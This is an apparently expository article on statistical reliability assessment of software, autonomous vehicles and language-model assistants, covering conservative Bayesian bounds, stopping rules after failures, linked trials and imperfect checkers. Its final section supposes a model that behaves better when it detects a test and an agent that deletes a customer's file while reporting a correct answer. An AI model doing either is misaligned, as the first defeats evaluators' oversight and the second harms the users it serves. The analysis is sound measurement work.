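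The last figure is much higher than the 69 million miles needed for a single version with no predecessor. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor was 90% confident that the single version met the goal, but does not have that much confidence in the new version. The two statements imply only that the new version meets the goal with probability at least φ + θ − 1, which is 70% here. With 70% confidence and no old record, the claim would take 194 million miles, so the old record saves only 17 million. When φ is 0.99, it saves 60 million out of 79 million.

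### When more old miles require more new ones

The formula also gives the requirement for other lengths of the old record.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse (φ) | No old miles | 69 million clean old miles | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 million new miles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 79 million | 19 million | 0 | 0 | 867 million |
| 0.95 | 112 million | 72 million | 20 million | 111 million | 1,020 million |
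| 0.8 | 194 million | 177 million | 167 million | 258 million | 1,167 million |

Each row except the first falls and then rises. At first, clean miles on the old version make it less likely that both versions just miss the bound. Once that possibility is nearly ruled out, further miles only help to distinguish an old version at the goal from one that is almost perfect. A version exactly at the goal would average 1.09 deaths in 10 billion miles and has a 34% chance of none, so 10 billion miles without a death triple the odds in favour of the almost perfect one. Under the worst-case prior, the new version misses the bound when the old one is almost perfect, so the row rises. Zhao and colleagues call this rising stage "too good to be true".

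If φ is below about 0.96 in this example, the new version needs some testing however long the old version's record is. The rise begins to matter once the old record approaches 1/ε trials. That would take very long for a goal set in deaths per mile, but not for more modest goals. With a goal of 1 in 100,000, a bound of 1 in 1,000, θ = 0.9 and φ = 0.99, the rise would make new testing necessary again after about 154,000 failure-free requests to the old version, a number many assistants handle in a day.

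The belief behind this result is that if the old version is extremely good, the new one must be slightly inadequate. Salako and colleagues expect readers to reject it. Experience gives it little support, but the two statements do not exclude it. They treat an implausible worst case as a reason to look for a premise that the assessor holds but forgot to state.

One such premise is that φ applies however reliable the old version turns out to be. Clean miles on A then leave the confidence that B is no worse at φ, and

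P(x_B ≤ b) ≥ φ · P(x_A ≤ b),

with both probabilities taken after the old record. For φ = 0.99 this is 94% after 69 million old miles. It rises towards 99% as the old record grows and never turns back. The premise is stronger than it looks, however. A bug fix may well improve a poor system with 95% probability and still be more likely to harm an almost perfect one, because there is little left to improve and as much to break.

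### What supports a claim of improvement

Some kinds of change support the premise better than others. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. If the monitor can only prevent dangerous failures, the new system fails only on demands where the old one would also have failed, so x_B cannot exceed x_A, whatever x_A is. The remaining doubt is that added safety equipment can, in rare cases, cause failures of its own. If developers have instead rebuilt the software with a better method, the evidence is about the method. The new version may still be less reliable, because the old one may have turned out unusually well for its method, or the new one unusually badly.

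A similar argument can work for a move from a harsh environment to a mild one. Suppose the assistant gets 1 in 1,000 refund disputes wrong and 1 in 100,000 simple account queries. If a test contains equal numbers of each, its failure probability is about 1 in 2,000. If only 10% of requests in use are disputes, that falls to about 1 in 9,200. A failure-free test therefore supports the same bound on the failure probability in use, provided that the disputes in the test resemble real ones and the testers were right about which requests are difficult for this assistant. If they only know that disputes are harder for assistants in general, the improvement holds on average across assistants, and this one could be an exception.

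The assessor may also have separate grounds for confidence in the new version. In one set of calculations, Salako and colleagues use a bound of one death in 100 million miles, a goal 100 times stricter, θ = 0.9 and φ = 0.95. The old version has driven 75.5 million clean miles, the distance a single version needs for 95% confidence. If the 90% confidence in the goal applies only to the old version, their formula requires 79 million clean miles from the new one. If the assessor can defend the same 90% for each version, it requires 51 million. In that second case, the "proven in use" argument saves about a third of the miles a fresh test would need, but the assessor has to defend the 90% a second time.

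The formula behaves oddly again when there is very little experience of the old version. After a single clean mile on A, it requires 81 million miles of B, more than if A had never existed. The worst-case prior here includes a 5% chance that B meets its goal and A fails on every mile. One clean mile on A rules that case out, so its 5% no longer counts towards confidence in B. Nobody believes that a car on the road causes a death on every mile, so the assessor could exclude this case by adding one easily defended statement.

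### Replacing a system with a better one

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) addresses a related question about the average failure probability. Its example is a nuclear station that replaces its protection system with a new one built for the same job. The assessor again has some knowledge of the old system and confidence φ that the new one is no worse.

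Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any test of the new system, its worst-case average probability of failure per demand is 11%, because these beliefs allow up to an 11% chance that it always fails. Ten demands without a failure reduce the average to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.104%. No amount of testing can reduce it below 0.1%, because the beliefs also allow both systems to fail on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands.

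A chance of perfection removes this floor. If the assessor can also defend a 50% probability that the old system has no faults, both systems are perfect with probability at least 40%. After 10,000 clean demands on the new system, its worst-case average probability of failure per demand is about 1 in 27,000.

Littlewood and colleagues also prove that using the old system's complete distribution as the prior for the new one, a common shortcut that can seem cautious, is optimistic even if the new system is certain to be better. In one of their examples, the old system's failure probability has a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution, with a mean of about 1 in 1,000. If the assessor gives the new system the same prior, its mean failure probability falls to 1 in 112,000 after 100,000 demands without a failure. The highest mean consistent with a certain improvement is 1 in 38,000, about three times as high.

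An improvement can make failures harder to find. The redesign may have turned every poor version of the system into a better one that still fails about once in 28,000 demands. Under the old distribution, the failure rate was probably one that a long test would have exposed. The new system may fail rarely enough to pass the same test, so its clean record is weaker evidence. Pooling the miles of two vehicle versions was safe when φ was 1 because the worst-case prior placed all the doubt just above the bound, where a clean record reduces it least.

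### The first failure

So far both versions have had clean records. Now suppose that one of the n trials fails. The classical limit is the failure rate at which no more than one failure would have been a 5% event. With z for the average number of failures in n trials, this means

(1 + z) · e^(−z) = 0.05,

which gives z = 4.74. The limit is therefore 4.74/n instead of 3/n, or 58% higher. To show a bound of 1 in 1,000, a test with one failure has to include about 4,740 demands, compared with 2,995 for a clean one.

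The 95% confidence level holds only if the tester chose the longer test in advance. A developer who plans for 2,995 demands, sees a failure and then extends the test to 4,740 has given the system two chances to pass. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the first test and a 2.6% chance of failing once in it and then passing the extended test, so its total chance of passing is 7.6%.

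Restarting the count after each failure is much worse. At x = 1 in 1,000, developers need about 20 attempts on average to get a clean run of 3,000 demands. By then the system will have failed about 19 times in 19,000 demands. The classical limit is about 1 in 690 from all those demands, but 1 in 1,000 from the final run alone.

### Does a repair justify a fresh start?

After each failure, developers of safety-critical software have to repair the fault that caused it. A regulator might then treat the repaired software as new and require the original test again. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, show that this requirement can be lenient, although it appears strict because it gives no credit for the demands that succeeded before the failure. Their question came from the assessment of a reactor protection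 system, which required 99% confidence that the failure probability was below 1 in 1,000.

The calculation assumes that the repair leaves the probability of failure per demand unchanged, starts from a uniform prior and counts every demand, including the failed ones. A test without failures takes 4,602 demands. With one failure, the total rises to 6,635, wherever in the sequence the failure came. A second rule requires a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed. It also takes 4,602 demands without failures, but the total rises to 9,229 after one failure.

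| The first failure comes on demand | Further clean demands if the count restarts | Rule based on a bound for x | Rule based on the next 46 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,602 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 4,602 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

By the first rule, restarting is too lenient if the failure comes before demand 2,033 and too strict if it comes later. By the second, it is always too lenient. The reason is easiest to see for a system that runs continuously. After j failures in t hours, the uniform prior gives the chance of no failure in the next t₀ hours as

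(t/(t + t₀))^(j+1).

When t₀ is much shorter than t, the chance of a failure is about (j + 1)t₀/t. One failure therefore doubles the failure-free value and two triple it, so the total test time has to double or triple to bring the chance back to that value.

Littlewood and Wright prefer the second rule because a plant's operator wants to know how the system will perform, and a 99% bound leaves open how badly it might perform in the other 1%. The rule also makes every failure count against the system, even one on the last demand of the test. However, the rule assumes a uniform prior, and its results are only as sound as that assumption.

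The assumption that a repair changes nothing is deliberately pessimistic about the benefit of removing a fault. Removal should help, but nobody knows by how much, and Adams's study of IBM software found that many faults contribute almost nothing to the failure rate. The assumption is also optimistic, because it ignores the chance that a repair introduces a new fault worse than the old one. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their rules do not cover this possibility. An assessor could treat the repaired software as a new version with its own φ, but the two-version formulas above require failure-free records for both versions. Salako and colleagues leave the extension to failures for later work.

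Counting every demand also has a practical advantage. The reactor's testers found it convenient to group the tests by type of emergency, starting with all the simulated pipe breaks. The first failure in that order need not be the first in a random order, so they could not stop at the first failure and had to complete the batch. A rule that uses only the totals still works with grouped tests, because the order doesn't affect the totals.

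### Conservative rules after a failure

Salako and Muhammad keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three intervals, as in their comparison for clean records, and find the worst case after a failure. For the claim about the next 46 demands, with dividing points at 1 in a million and 1 in 50,000, the required number of demands rises from 39,294 to 59,357 after one failure and 82,957 after two. With the second dividing point at 1 in 100,000, it rises from 40,440 to 62,567 and then 86,230. The first failure adds about 20,000 demands, four times as many as under Littlewood and Wright's second rule.

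With the second dividing point at 1 in 10,000, their table shows the requirement rising from 46,861 demands to only 52,320. The second figure seems to be a mistake. If the middle interval's probability is all placed at 1 in 10,000, which the constraints allow, the chance of 46 more successes after 52,320 demands is 98.95%, below the required 99.01%. Their theorem then gives a requirement of about 61,000 demands.

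In some cases no later record is long enough. A failure proves that the system is not perfect, and in the worst case all the probability in the lowest interval belonged to perfect systems. The failure therefore wipes out the most favourable part of the prior. The next interval may have all its probability at its upper end, y₂, so even an endless run of successes cannot raise the guaranteed chance of m more above

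(1 − y₂)^m.

For the 46-demand claim, y₂ must be below about 1 in 4,600. An assessor whose dividing points are 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 can never recover from a single failure, because the guarantee stays below 95.5%. With only one dividing point, as in the basic statement P(x ≤ ε) = θ, a failure permanently reduces the guarantee to zero.

Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to defend, before the test, a belief that the system is very good but not perfect. This is an unusual thing to ask of developers, who don't normally argue that their system is imperfect.

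### How many miles make up for one death?

Zhao and colleagues avoid a permanent zero by setting a lowest possible death rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. This limit had no effect on the result for a single version with a clean record, but it has a large effect after a death. The assessor is 90% confident that the vehicle's death rate lies between that limit and the goal. A death is least likely at the lowest rate, so the worst-case prior puts the whole 90% there. The death then divides the odds in favour of the claim by b/10⁻¹⁵, or about 11 million.

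Suppose the death comes just after the 69 million miles without a death that gave 95% confidence in matching human drivers. The company blames bad luck, keeps its 90% prior confidence and asks to continue. To restore the claim, the fleet must drive about 1.5 billion more miles without a death, which would take RAND's hypothetical fleet 68 years. The classical calculation requires a total of 435 million miles when there has been one death.

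Much of this distance comes from the choice of the lowest rate. Lowering that rate by another factor of ten adds 211 million miles, so raising it to 1 in 10¹² would reduce the total from 1.56 billion to about 920 million. The effect grows with the number of deaths. For a bound 20% below the human rate and 43 deaths on record, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 79 billion miles, while a uniform prior requires 6.4 billion. They consider the extra miles necessary to avoid hidden optimism, but an assessor who used these figures would have to defend the lowest rate as carefully as θ.

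They also calculate how many extra miles the company would need to restore the claim its clean record supported before the death, depending on when the death occurs. A billion clean miles support the claim that the death rate is about 13 times lower than the human one, and restoring that claim after a death takes about 16 billion more miles. The extra distance peaks at roughly 66 billion miles, for a death after about 20 billion clean miles, then falls towards 1/ε, or 9.2 billion miles, as the clean record before the death gets longer.

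Zhao and colleagues call this value a ceiling, though it limits the extra miles only when the earlier record is extremely long. By then the supported bound b is only slightly above the goal, and the worst-case prior has its favourable point at ε instead of the lowest rate. The death multiplies the odds by ε/b, and n₂ further clean miles multiply them by about e^((b − ε)n₂). To cancel the death, n₂ must satisfy

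(b − ε) · n₂ = ln(b/ε).

When b is very close to ε, the right-hand side is nearly (b − ε)/ε, so n₂ is about 1/ε regardless of θ and c. This is the average distance between deaths for a fleet that exactly meets its goal.

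## What if trials are linked or failures go unseen, as with language models?

Suppose the billing assistant has given 10,000 replies without a serious error, in 100 conversations of 100 turns each. If every turn is an independent trial, the rule of three limits the failure probability to 0.03% per turn. But an assistant that misreads a customer's contract in the first turn may give bad advice in all the others. If the turns in a conversation always succeed or fail together, the record amounts to only 100 trials and the limit is 3%. The right figure usually lies between these two, but a clean record can't show where because it contains no pattern of failures to study.

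The assessor can avoid part of this problem by making the claim about whole conversations instead of turns. After 100 conversations without a serious error, the assessor can claim that at most 3% of conversations contain one, however closely the turns are linked. This still assumes that the conversations are independent, but Zhao points out that separate requests can share a customer, an incident, a set of retrieved documents or a route through the provider's servers. For example, one wrong policy document could cause errors in every conversation that relies on it.

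### Klotz's model of dependent trials

In 1973 Klotz proposed a simple model of trials that may depend on each other. It keeps the overall failure probability x and adds a second number, here called q, which is the probability that a trial fails if the one before it failed. For the long-run share of failures to stay at x, the probability of a failure straight after a success has to be

(1 − q)x / (1 − x).

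The chance of n successes in a row is therefore

(1 − x) · [1 − (1 − q)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

When q equals x, a failure has no effect on the next trial and the expression reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. When q is larger than x, failures come in runs with an average length of 1/(1 − q). For a given x, longer runs begin less often, so a system with clustered failures is more likely to complete a long test without a failure.

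The table applies the model to the 100 conversations, assuming that each starts afresh.

| Chance that a failure follows a failure (q) | Average run of failures, if the conversation never ended | 95% limit on x per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (practically independent) | 1 turn | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 2 turns | 0.06% |
| 0.9 | 10 turns | 0.27% |
| 0.99 | 100 turns | 1.5% |
| 1 | Endless | 3% |

Moderate clustering has little effect on the limit, which only doubles when half of all failures lead straight to another. The effect is large when one early mistake ruins most of a conversation. Developers could estimate q from minor errors, which are common enough to study, but they would have to argue that serious errors cluster in the same way.

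### Putting the doubt into the prior

An assessor may think the trials are probably independent without being sure. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, add this doubt to conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). Their assessor has a complete prior for x and gives one probability that the trials are positively dependent (q above x) and another that they are negatively dependent (q below x). The assessor specifies nothing else about q. The method finds the lowest posterior confidence in the claimed bound b that is consistent with these beliefs.

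They try three Beta priors, each with a mean failure probability of 1 in 10,000, and assign a 5% probability to each kind of dependence. At first, the guaranteed confidence that x is below 1 in 10,000 stays close to the figure for independent trials. Later it peaks and then falls towards zero, even though the system has never failed. With the Beta(1, 10,000) prior, their formula gives a confidence of 63% before the test, about 83% after 22,000 failure-free demands, 65% after 100,000 and 17% after a million.

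A second paper, Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drops the complete prior and asks only for confidence θ that x is at most the engineering goal ε. Let δ be the prior probability of positive dependence, and suppose it is no larger than 1 − θ. Leaving negative dependence aside, the guaranteed confidence after n clean trials is

c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − δ)(1 − b)ⁿ + δ(1 − b)].

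The new last term in the denominator represents a system that only just misses the bound and has q = 1, so that either every trial succeeds or every trial fails. Such a system produces a clean record with probability 1 − b however many trials the test has, so more testing reduces the other two terms but not this one.

In one of their examples, the assessor is 75% confident that the system meets a goal of 1 failure in 100,000 demands, and wants to claim 1 in 10,000. With a 5% doubt about independence, confidence in the claim peaks at about 90% after some 35,000 failure-free demands, when it would be nearly 99% without the doubt. With the doubt, it falls to 9% after 500,000 failure-free demands, because the worst-case prior puts the whole 75% exactly at the goal, and a system that fails once in 100,000 demands would probably have failed by then.

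Negative dependence, by contrast, barely affects the chance of a clean record. A system that just meets the goal is almost equally likely to pass whether its failures are independent or always isolated.

### The price of a small doubt

Salako and Zhao calculate the bound an assessor can claim with 99% confidence after 100,000 clean tests, when the goal is 1 in 100,000. If the assessor is certain that the trials are independent, the bound is 4.7 in 100,000. At δ = 0.35%, they report a bound of 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. They don't state the prior confidence beside these figures, but 70% reproduces their results for independent trials. With that value, the formula gives the following bounds.

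| Prior probability of positive dependence (δ) | Bound claimed with 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 5.2 in 100,000 |
| 0.2% | 6.2 in 100,000 |
| 0.25% | 8.0 in 100,000 |
| 0.27% | 3.7% |
| 0.35% | 26% |

(The last row is higher than their published 0.1, which the formula gives at δ = 0.29%.)

The claim is barely affected if δ, the probability that trials are linked, is 0.2%, but it fails if δ is 0.27%. For 99% confidence, the weight of a good system must be at least 99 times the weight of all the alternatives combined. The failure-free record cuts the weight of a system at the goal from 70% to about 26%, so the alternatives can weigh at most a ninety-ninth of that, or 0.26%. Once δ exceeds this limit, linked systems alone use up the permitted 1% of doubt. Few assessors could defend a probability of dependence as low as one in 400.

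A chance of perfection removes the later decline. If θ is the probability that the system has no faults, its weight never shrinks, and the confidence rises towards

θ / (θ + δ(1 − b)).

With θ = 70%, no amount of testing lets an assessor reach 95% unless δ is below about 3.7%, or 99% unless δ is below about 0.7%.

In the worst case, however, a system with q = 1 that has succeeded once will never fail in the same sequence, since the probability of a failure after a success is zero. An assessor can therefore lose confidence that x is below b even though the expected number of failures in the rest of the run has not increased. Salako and Zhao suggest separately studying the chance of future failure-free operation, which would have its own worst case. Their result matters more when future use starts a new sequence, as when a company installs the software at a second site. It also matters if the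 tests were all easy or the checker missed every failure, because future use could then go badly even though the test went well. Salako and Zhao give both as explanations for long runs of success.

Failures can eventually help raise confidence. A system that has both succeeded and failed cannot have q = 1, so the worst case must involve weaker dependence, and a long enough run of later successes rules that case out. In calculations for vehicles with a few recorded deaths, confidence can approach certainty, although each death greatly increases the distance required. But if the failures were isolated and δ is at least as large as θ, confidence is zero however many trials follow.

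### Failures that nobody records

A checker that misses failures also makes a record look too good. Suppose it catches each failure independently with probability s. A trial then produces a recorded failure with probability sx, and the chance of an empty log after n trials is (1 − sx)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

x ≈ 3/(ns).

For 10,000 conversations with no recorded error, the limit is:

- 0.033%, or 1 in 3,000, if the checker catches 90% of failures;
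- 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700, if it catches half;
- 0.3%, or 1 in 330, if it catches a tenth.

If s is unknown, an empty log puts no upper limit on x, because a checker that never reports anything would also leave the log empty. The assessor needs a lower limit on s, and can get one by planting known failures among the conversations. If the checker catches all of 30 planted failures, s is at least 88% with 97.5% confidence. Using 97.5% confidence for the conversations as well gives x ≤ 3.69/(10,000 × 0.88), or about 0.042%, with at least 95% confidence overall. A few dozen planted failures therefore make up for most of the assessor's uncertainty about s, provided that they are as hard to spot as real ones.

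Real failures may be harder to detect. Zhao cites a study of three language model families by Zhou and colleagues. Models adapted to follow instructions avoided fewer questions than earlier models but gave plausible wrong answers more often, and people checking the answers overlooked some errors, especially on difficult questions. Companies often use a second language model as the checker, and Zhao notes that such judges can favour answers that are longer, in a certain position or similar to their own. If the judge gets a billing rule wrong in the same way as the assistant, it will miss that error every time, so s is zero for that kind of failure.

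Repairs make this worse, because a detection rate measured before them may no longer apply afterwards. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 serious errors in a million conversations, the checker catches 900, and the developers remove the causes of all 900. The checker then finds no errors in the next million conversations, and an assessor who still uses s = 0.9 calculates an upper limit of 3.3 errors per million. The true figure is 100 per million, because all the remaining errors are of the kind that the checker misses.

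Doubt about the checker also limits the confidence that CBI can give. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the assistant meets a very strict goal, but allows a 5% chance that it misses the bound and the checker cannot detect its failures. Even an endless run with no recorded failures cannot raise the guaranteed confidence above 0.90/(0.90 + 0.05), or 94.7%, so claiming 95% requires testing the checker.

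### Why reliability belongs to a model in a given use

Zhao argues that nobody can state a language model's reliability in general. A claim has to name the users, the service they need, what counts as a failure, and the model version with its instructions, filters and information sources. Two customers may disagree about whether a refusal is a failure.

Even the same request can be worded in many ways. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A test that uses one wording per question therefore gives little evidence about other wordings. The assessor needs to know how often customers use each wording as well as how often they ask each question. Zhao calls the chance of success across the wordings of one request "local probabilistic robustness".

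*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) turns some of these ideas into a statistical method called HIP-LLM. The paper defines reliability as the probability of no failure over a stated number of future tasks drawn from a given operational profile. Reliability in this sense can depend heavily on the profile. GPT-4o's scores on the two reading tests mentioned earlier give about a 26% chance of ten correct answers in a row if nine in ten questions come from the easier test, but only a 0.5% chance if nine in ten come from the harder one.

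HIP-LLM divides tasks into broad domains, such as law and coding, and splits each domain into subdomains, such as coding in Python and in C++. It treats the domains as independent but lets results in one subdomain influence beliefs about others in the same domain. The operational profile weights the results at each level. The data come from several benchmark datasets, and the assessor assumes the mix of tasks.

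HIP-LLM uses a set of priors instead of one and reports the range of posterior results. This resembles CBI, but HIP-LLM's priors all have the same mathematical form and differ only in their parameters, while CBI considers every prior that fits the assessor's statements. The upper end of a HIP-LLM range is therefore the worst case only within the chosen family, and CBI can find a worse one.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that tasks are independent and limit the method to uses where each task starts in a session with no memory of earlier tasks. They exclude long conversations and agents (systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions) because earlier steps affect later ones. The links between subdomains in their model concern what the assessor learns about related tasks and don't account for one failure leading to another.

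### Measuring failures near 1 in 100,000

In engineering, "five nines" means a success rate of 99.999%, or ten failures per million trials. An ordinary random test needs about 10 million trials to estimate such a rate with a standard error of one in a million. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, try to reduce that number by testing a model on the questions it is most likely to get wrong.

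They took nine school maths problems and varied the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each. They had three small language models answer each version several times and took a majority vote over each model's answers. The remaining failures clustered on particular values. In a problem about coloured balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7, one of 31 possible values. Voting removes occasional errors but does little for those the model makes almost every time, because repeated answers to the same question are linked trials.

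Kim and colleagues use a procedure that starts with random questions, finds failures, and then draws more questions like the ones that failed. To correct for the uneven sampling, they multiply each failure by

P(question) / Q(question),

where P is the original probability of drawing the question and Q is its probability in the adjusted test. If half the test questions use 2/7 instead of one in 31, each failure among them counts as 2/31 of a failure. The average then estimates the failure rate under the original mix. They also draw a share of the questions from the original distribution, so that no kind of question disappears from the test.

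For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, this method needed 156 times fewer questions than random sampling to reach the same precision. Most of the other savings were far smaller, often between two and ten times. On another problem, with a vote over 16 answers, the measured failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. All three models scored above 99.9%, but Qwen failed more than twice as often as gpt-oss-20b. Qwen's failure rate reached 7% on one of the nine problems.

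These rates also depend on the mix of questions. With a vote over 24 answers, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.034% of the problems about coloured balls. If 82% of those failures involved 2/7, its failure rate was about 0.9% on questions with that fraction and 0.006% on the rest. Someone who often needs two-sevenths of a number would therefore see a much higher failure rate than someone who never does.

Kim and colleagues found no failures for some combinations of model and problem. For these, they report an upper limit on the failure rate of 5.3 in a million, based on an evaluation size of one million. The rule of three would give 3 in a million. Their limit is higher because they use a two-sided 99% interval, which leaves 0.5% for the upper end, and −ln 0.005 is about 5.3.

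To save money, however, the researchers formed the votes in the million trials by drawing repeatedly from 16 to 40 stored answers from each model to each question. At the vote sizes with no failures, the stored answers are enough for only about 100,000 to 500,000 separate votes per problem. Counting only those, the same formula gives limits between about 11 and 53 in a million. These all miss the five-nines target of 10 in a million, which the limit of 5.3 from counting all million trials would meet.

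The targeted sampling could not help in these cases either. It adjusts only after a failure, so without one it keeps drawing questions at random. An assessor who concentrated the test on suspicious questions and saw no failures would have good evidence about those questions but less about the others. If a tenth of the test still came from the original mix, the guaranteed limit on x would be about 30/n, ten times the usual limit.

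Developers also publish success rates without saying how uncertain they are. Kim and colleagues quote OpenAI's figure that GPT-5.2 Thinking broke no rule in 99.9441% of internal safety tests, and calculate that this would mean over 500 violations per million queries. One violation in 1,789 tests would give that percentage, with a 95% upper limit of about 2,650 violations per million. So would 100 violations in 178,900 tests, but the upper limit would then be about 660 per million. Even for a published score of 100%, readers would need the number of tests to calculate a limit. None of these bounds covers inputs chosen to cause a failure.

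### Several models and nine chemicals

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, extend HIP-LLM to systems in which several language models work together. Their test system looks up a chemical on the European Chemicals Agency's website and lists its official hazard warnings. An answer counts as correct only if it contains exactly the warnings in the agency's record. They gave the final step to three different models and compared each with a majority vote of all three.

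Each model processed nine chemicals ten times. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 20 runs on chemicals with one warning or in 70 runs on chemicals with several. Assuming that 80% of future chemicals would have several warnings, the method put the model's average failure probability between 0.05% and 3.6%. These are the lowest and highest posterior means over the set of priors, so the upper figure is less strict than a 95% limit. For the 70 runs alone, the method's upper figure is 2.6%, and the classical 95% limit is 4.2%.

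The ten runs on one chemical are far from independent, since a model that reads a page correctly once will probably do so again. Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledge that their 267 usable runs could carry as little information as nine independent ones. When they counted chemicals instead of runs, the range for GPT-5-mini widened to between 0.4% and 33.5%. By the classical method, nine trials without a failure give a 95% upper limit of 28% on the failure rate. Repeating the same input shows whether a model's answers vary, but it gives almost no information about how the model will do on the next chemical.

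A hierarchical prior can also raise the failure rates that remain plausible after a clean record. None of the three models failed in its 18 or 20 runs on chemicals with a single warning, yet the upper ends of their ranges were 7.6%, 11.5% and 13.7%. The first figure is for GPT-5-mini, which never failed on the harder chemicals either, so it reflects only the set of priors and a short clean record. The other two are higher because the method also takes account of those models' failures on the harder chemicals. This makes sense if both kinds of chemical test the same skill. An assessor who doubts that they do should say so, because the single-warning data can't show whether they do.

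A voting system fails if the vote goes wrong or if the rule that combines the answers breaks down. With v for the probability of the second and Φ for the probability that at least two models fail, the total is

v + (1 − v)Φ.

Adding models cannot bring the vote's failure probability below v, the probability that the combining rule fails. Assuming v is 1 in 1,000, Tunctürk and colleagues estimated a failure probability of 3.6% to 6.2% for the vote. This is better than their estimate of 8.2% to 12.6% for the middle model, but no better than GPT-5-mini alone. If the combining rule fails on 5% of demands, the vote loses much of its advantage over the middle model.

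The vote failed less often than predicted. On chemicals with several warnings, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69 runs and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70. If their failures were independent, they would have failed together and outvoted GPT-5-mini about three times, but the vote failed only once. This is weak evidence that the models tend to fail on different inputs, because all of Gemini's failures came from a single chemical. They could still fail together if they misinterpret another chemical's warnings in the same way.

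### Agents, updates and recognised tests

Zhao suggests that one trial of an agent may have to be a complete task, from a defined starting state to a defined end. The assessor also has to check the agent's actions along the way, because an agent that deletes a customer's file and then gives the right answer has failed, even if a check of the answer alone records a success.

Suppose an agent has completed 200 tasks of 50 actions each without failure. Counting tasks gives a limit of 1.5% per task. Counting 10,000 independent actions gives 0.03% per action, which also comes to about 1.5% over 50 actions. The two methods give different limits for longer tasks. For 500 actions, the second gives about 14%, but only if actions after the fiftieth are no riskier than earlier ones. The record provides no evidence for this, because no task went beyond 50 actions. Later actions depend on what the agent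 has already changed and what it keeps in memory, and an early mistake can make the rest of the task harder.

Language model services may also change while the record is growing. Zhao cites work by Chen and colleagues that found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. Tunctürk and colleagues referred to two of their models by general names that did not specify a dated version. Changes to a system prompt, filter or document collection can matter as much as a new model.

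If 10,000 clean conversations are split equally among four versions of a model, the rule of three still limits the average failure probability across the versions to 0.03%. The limit for the latest version is 0.12%, because it handled only 2,500 of them. To use the other 7,500, the assessor has to justify confidence that the latest version is no worse than the earlier ones. If the provider doesn't announce its changes, the assessor may not know which conversations to count.

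A model might also behave better when it detects a test. Suppose it detects 90% of 10,000 tests and never fails those, but behaves in the rest as it would in ordinary use. The calculation is the same as for a checker that misses 90% of failures, so the limit rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. If the model detects every test, the clean record gives no limit on failures in ordinary use, and more tests of the same kind would not help. The assessor could instead check a random sample of real conversations after release, though by then a failure may already have harmed a customer.
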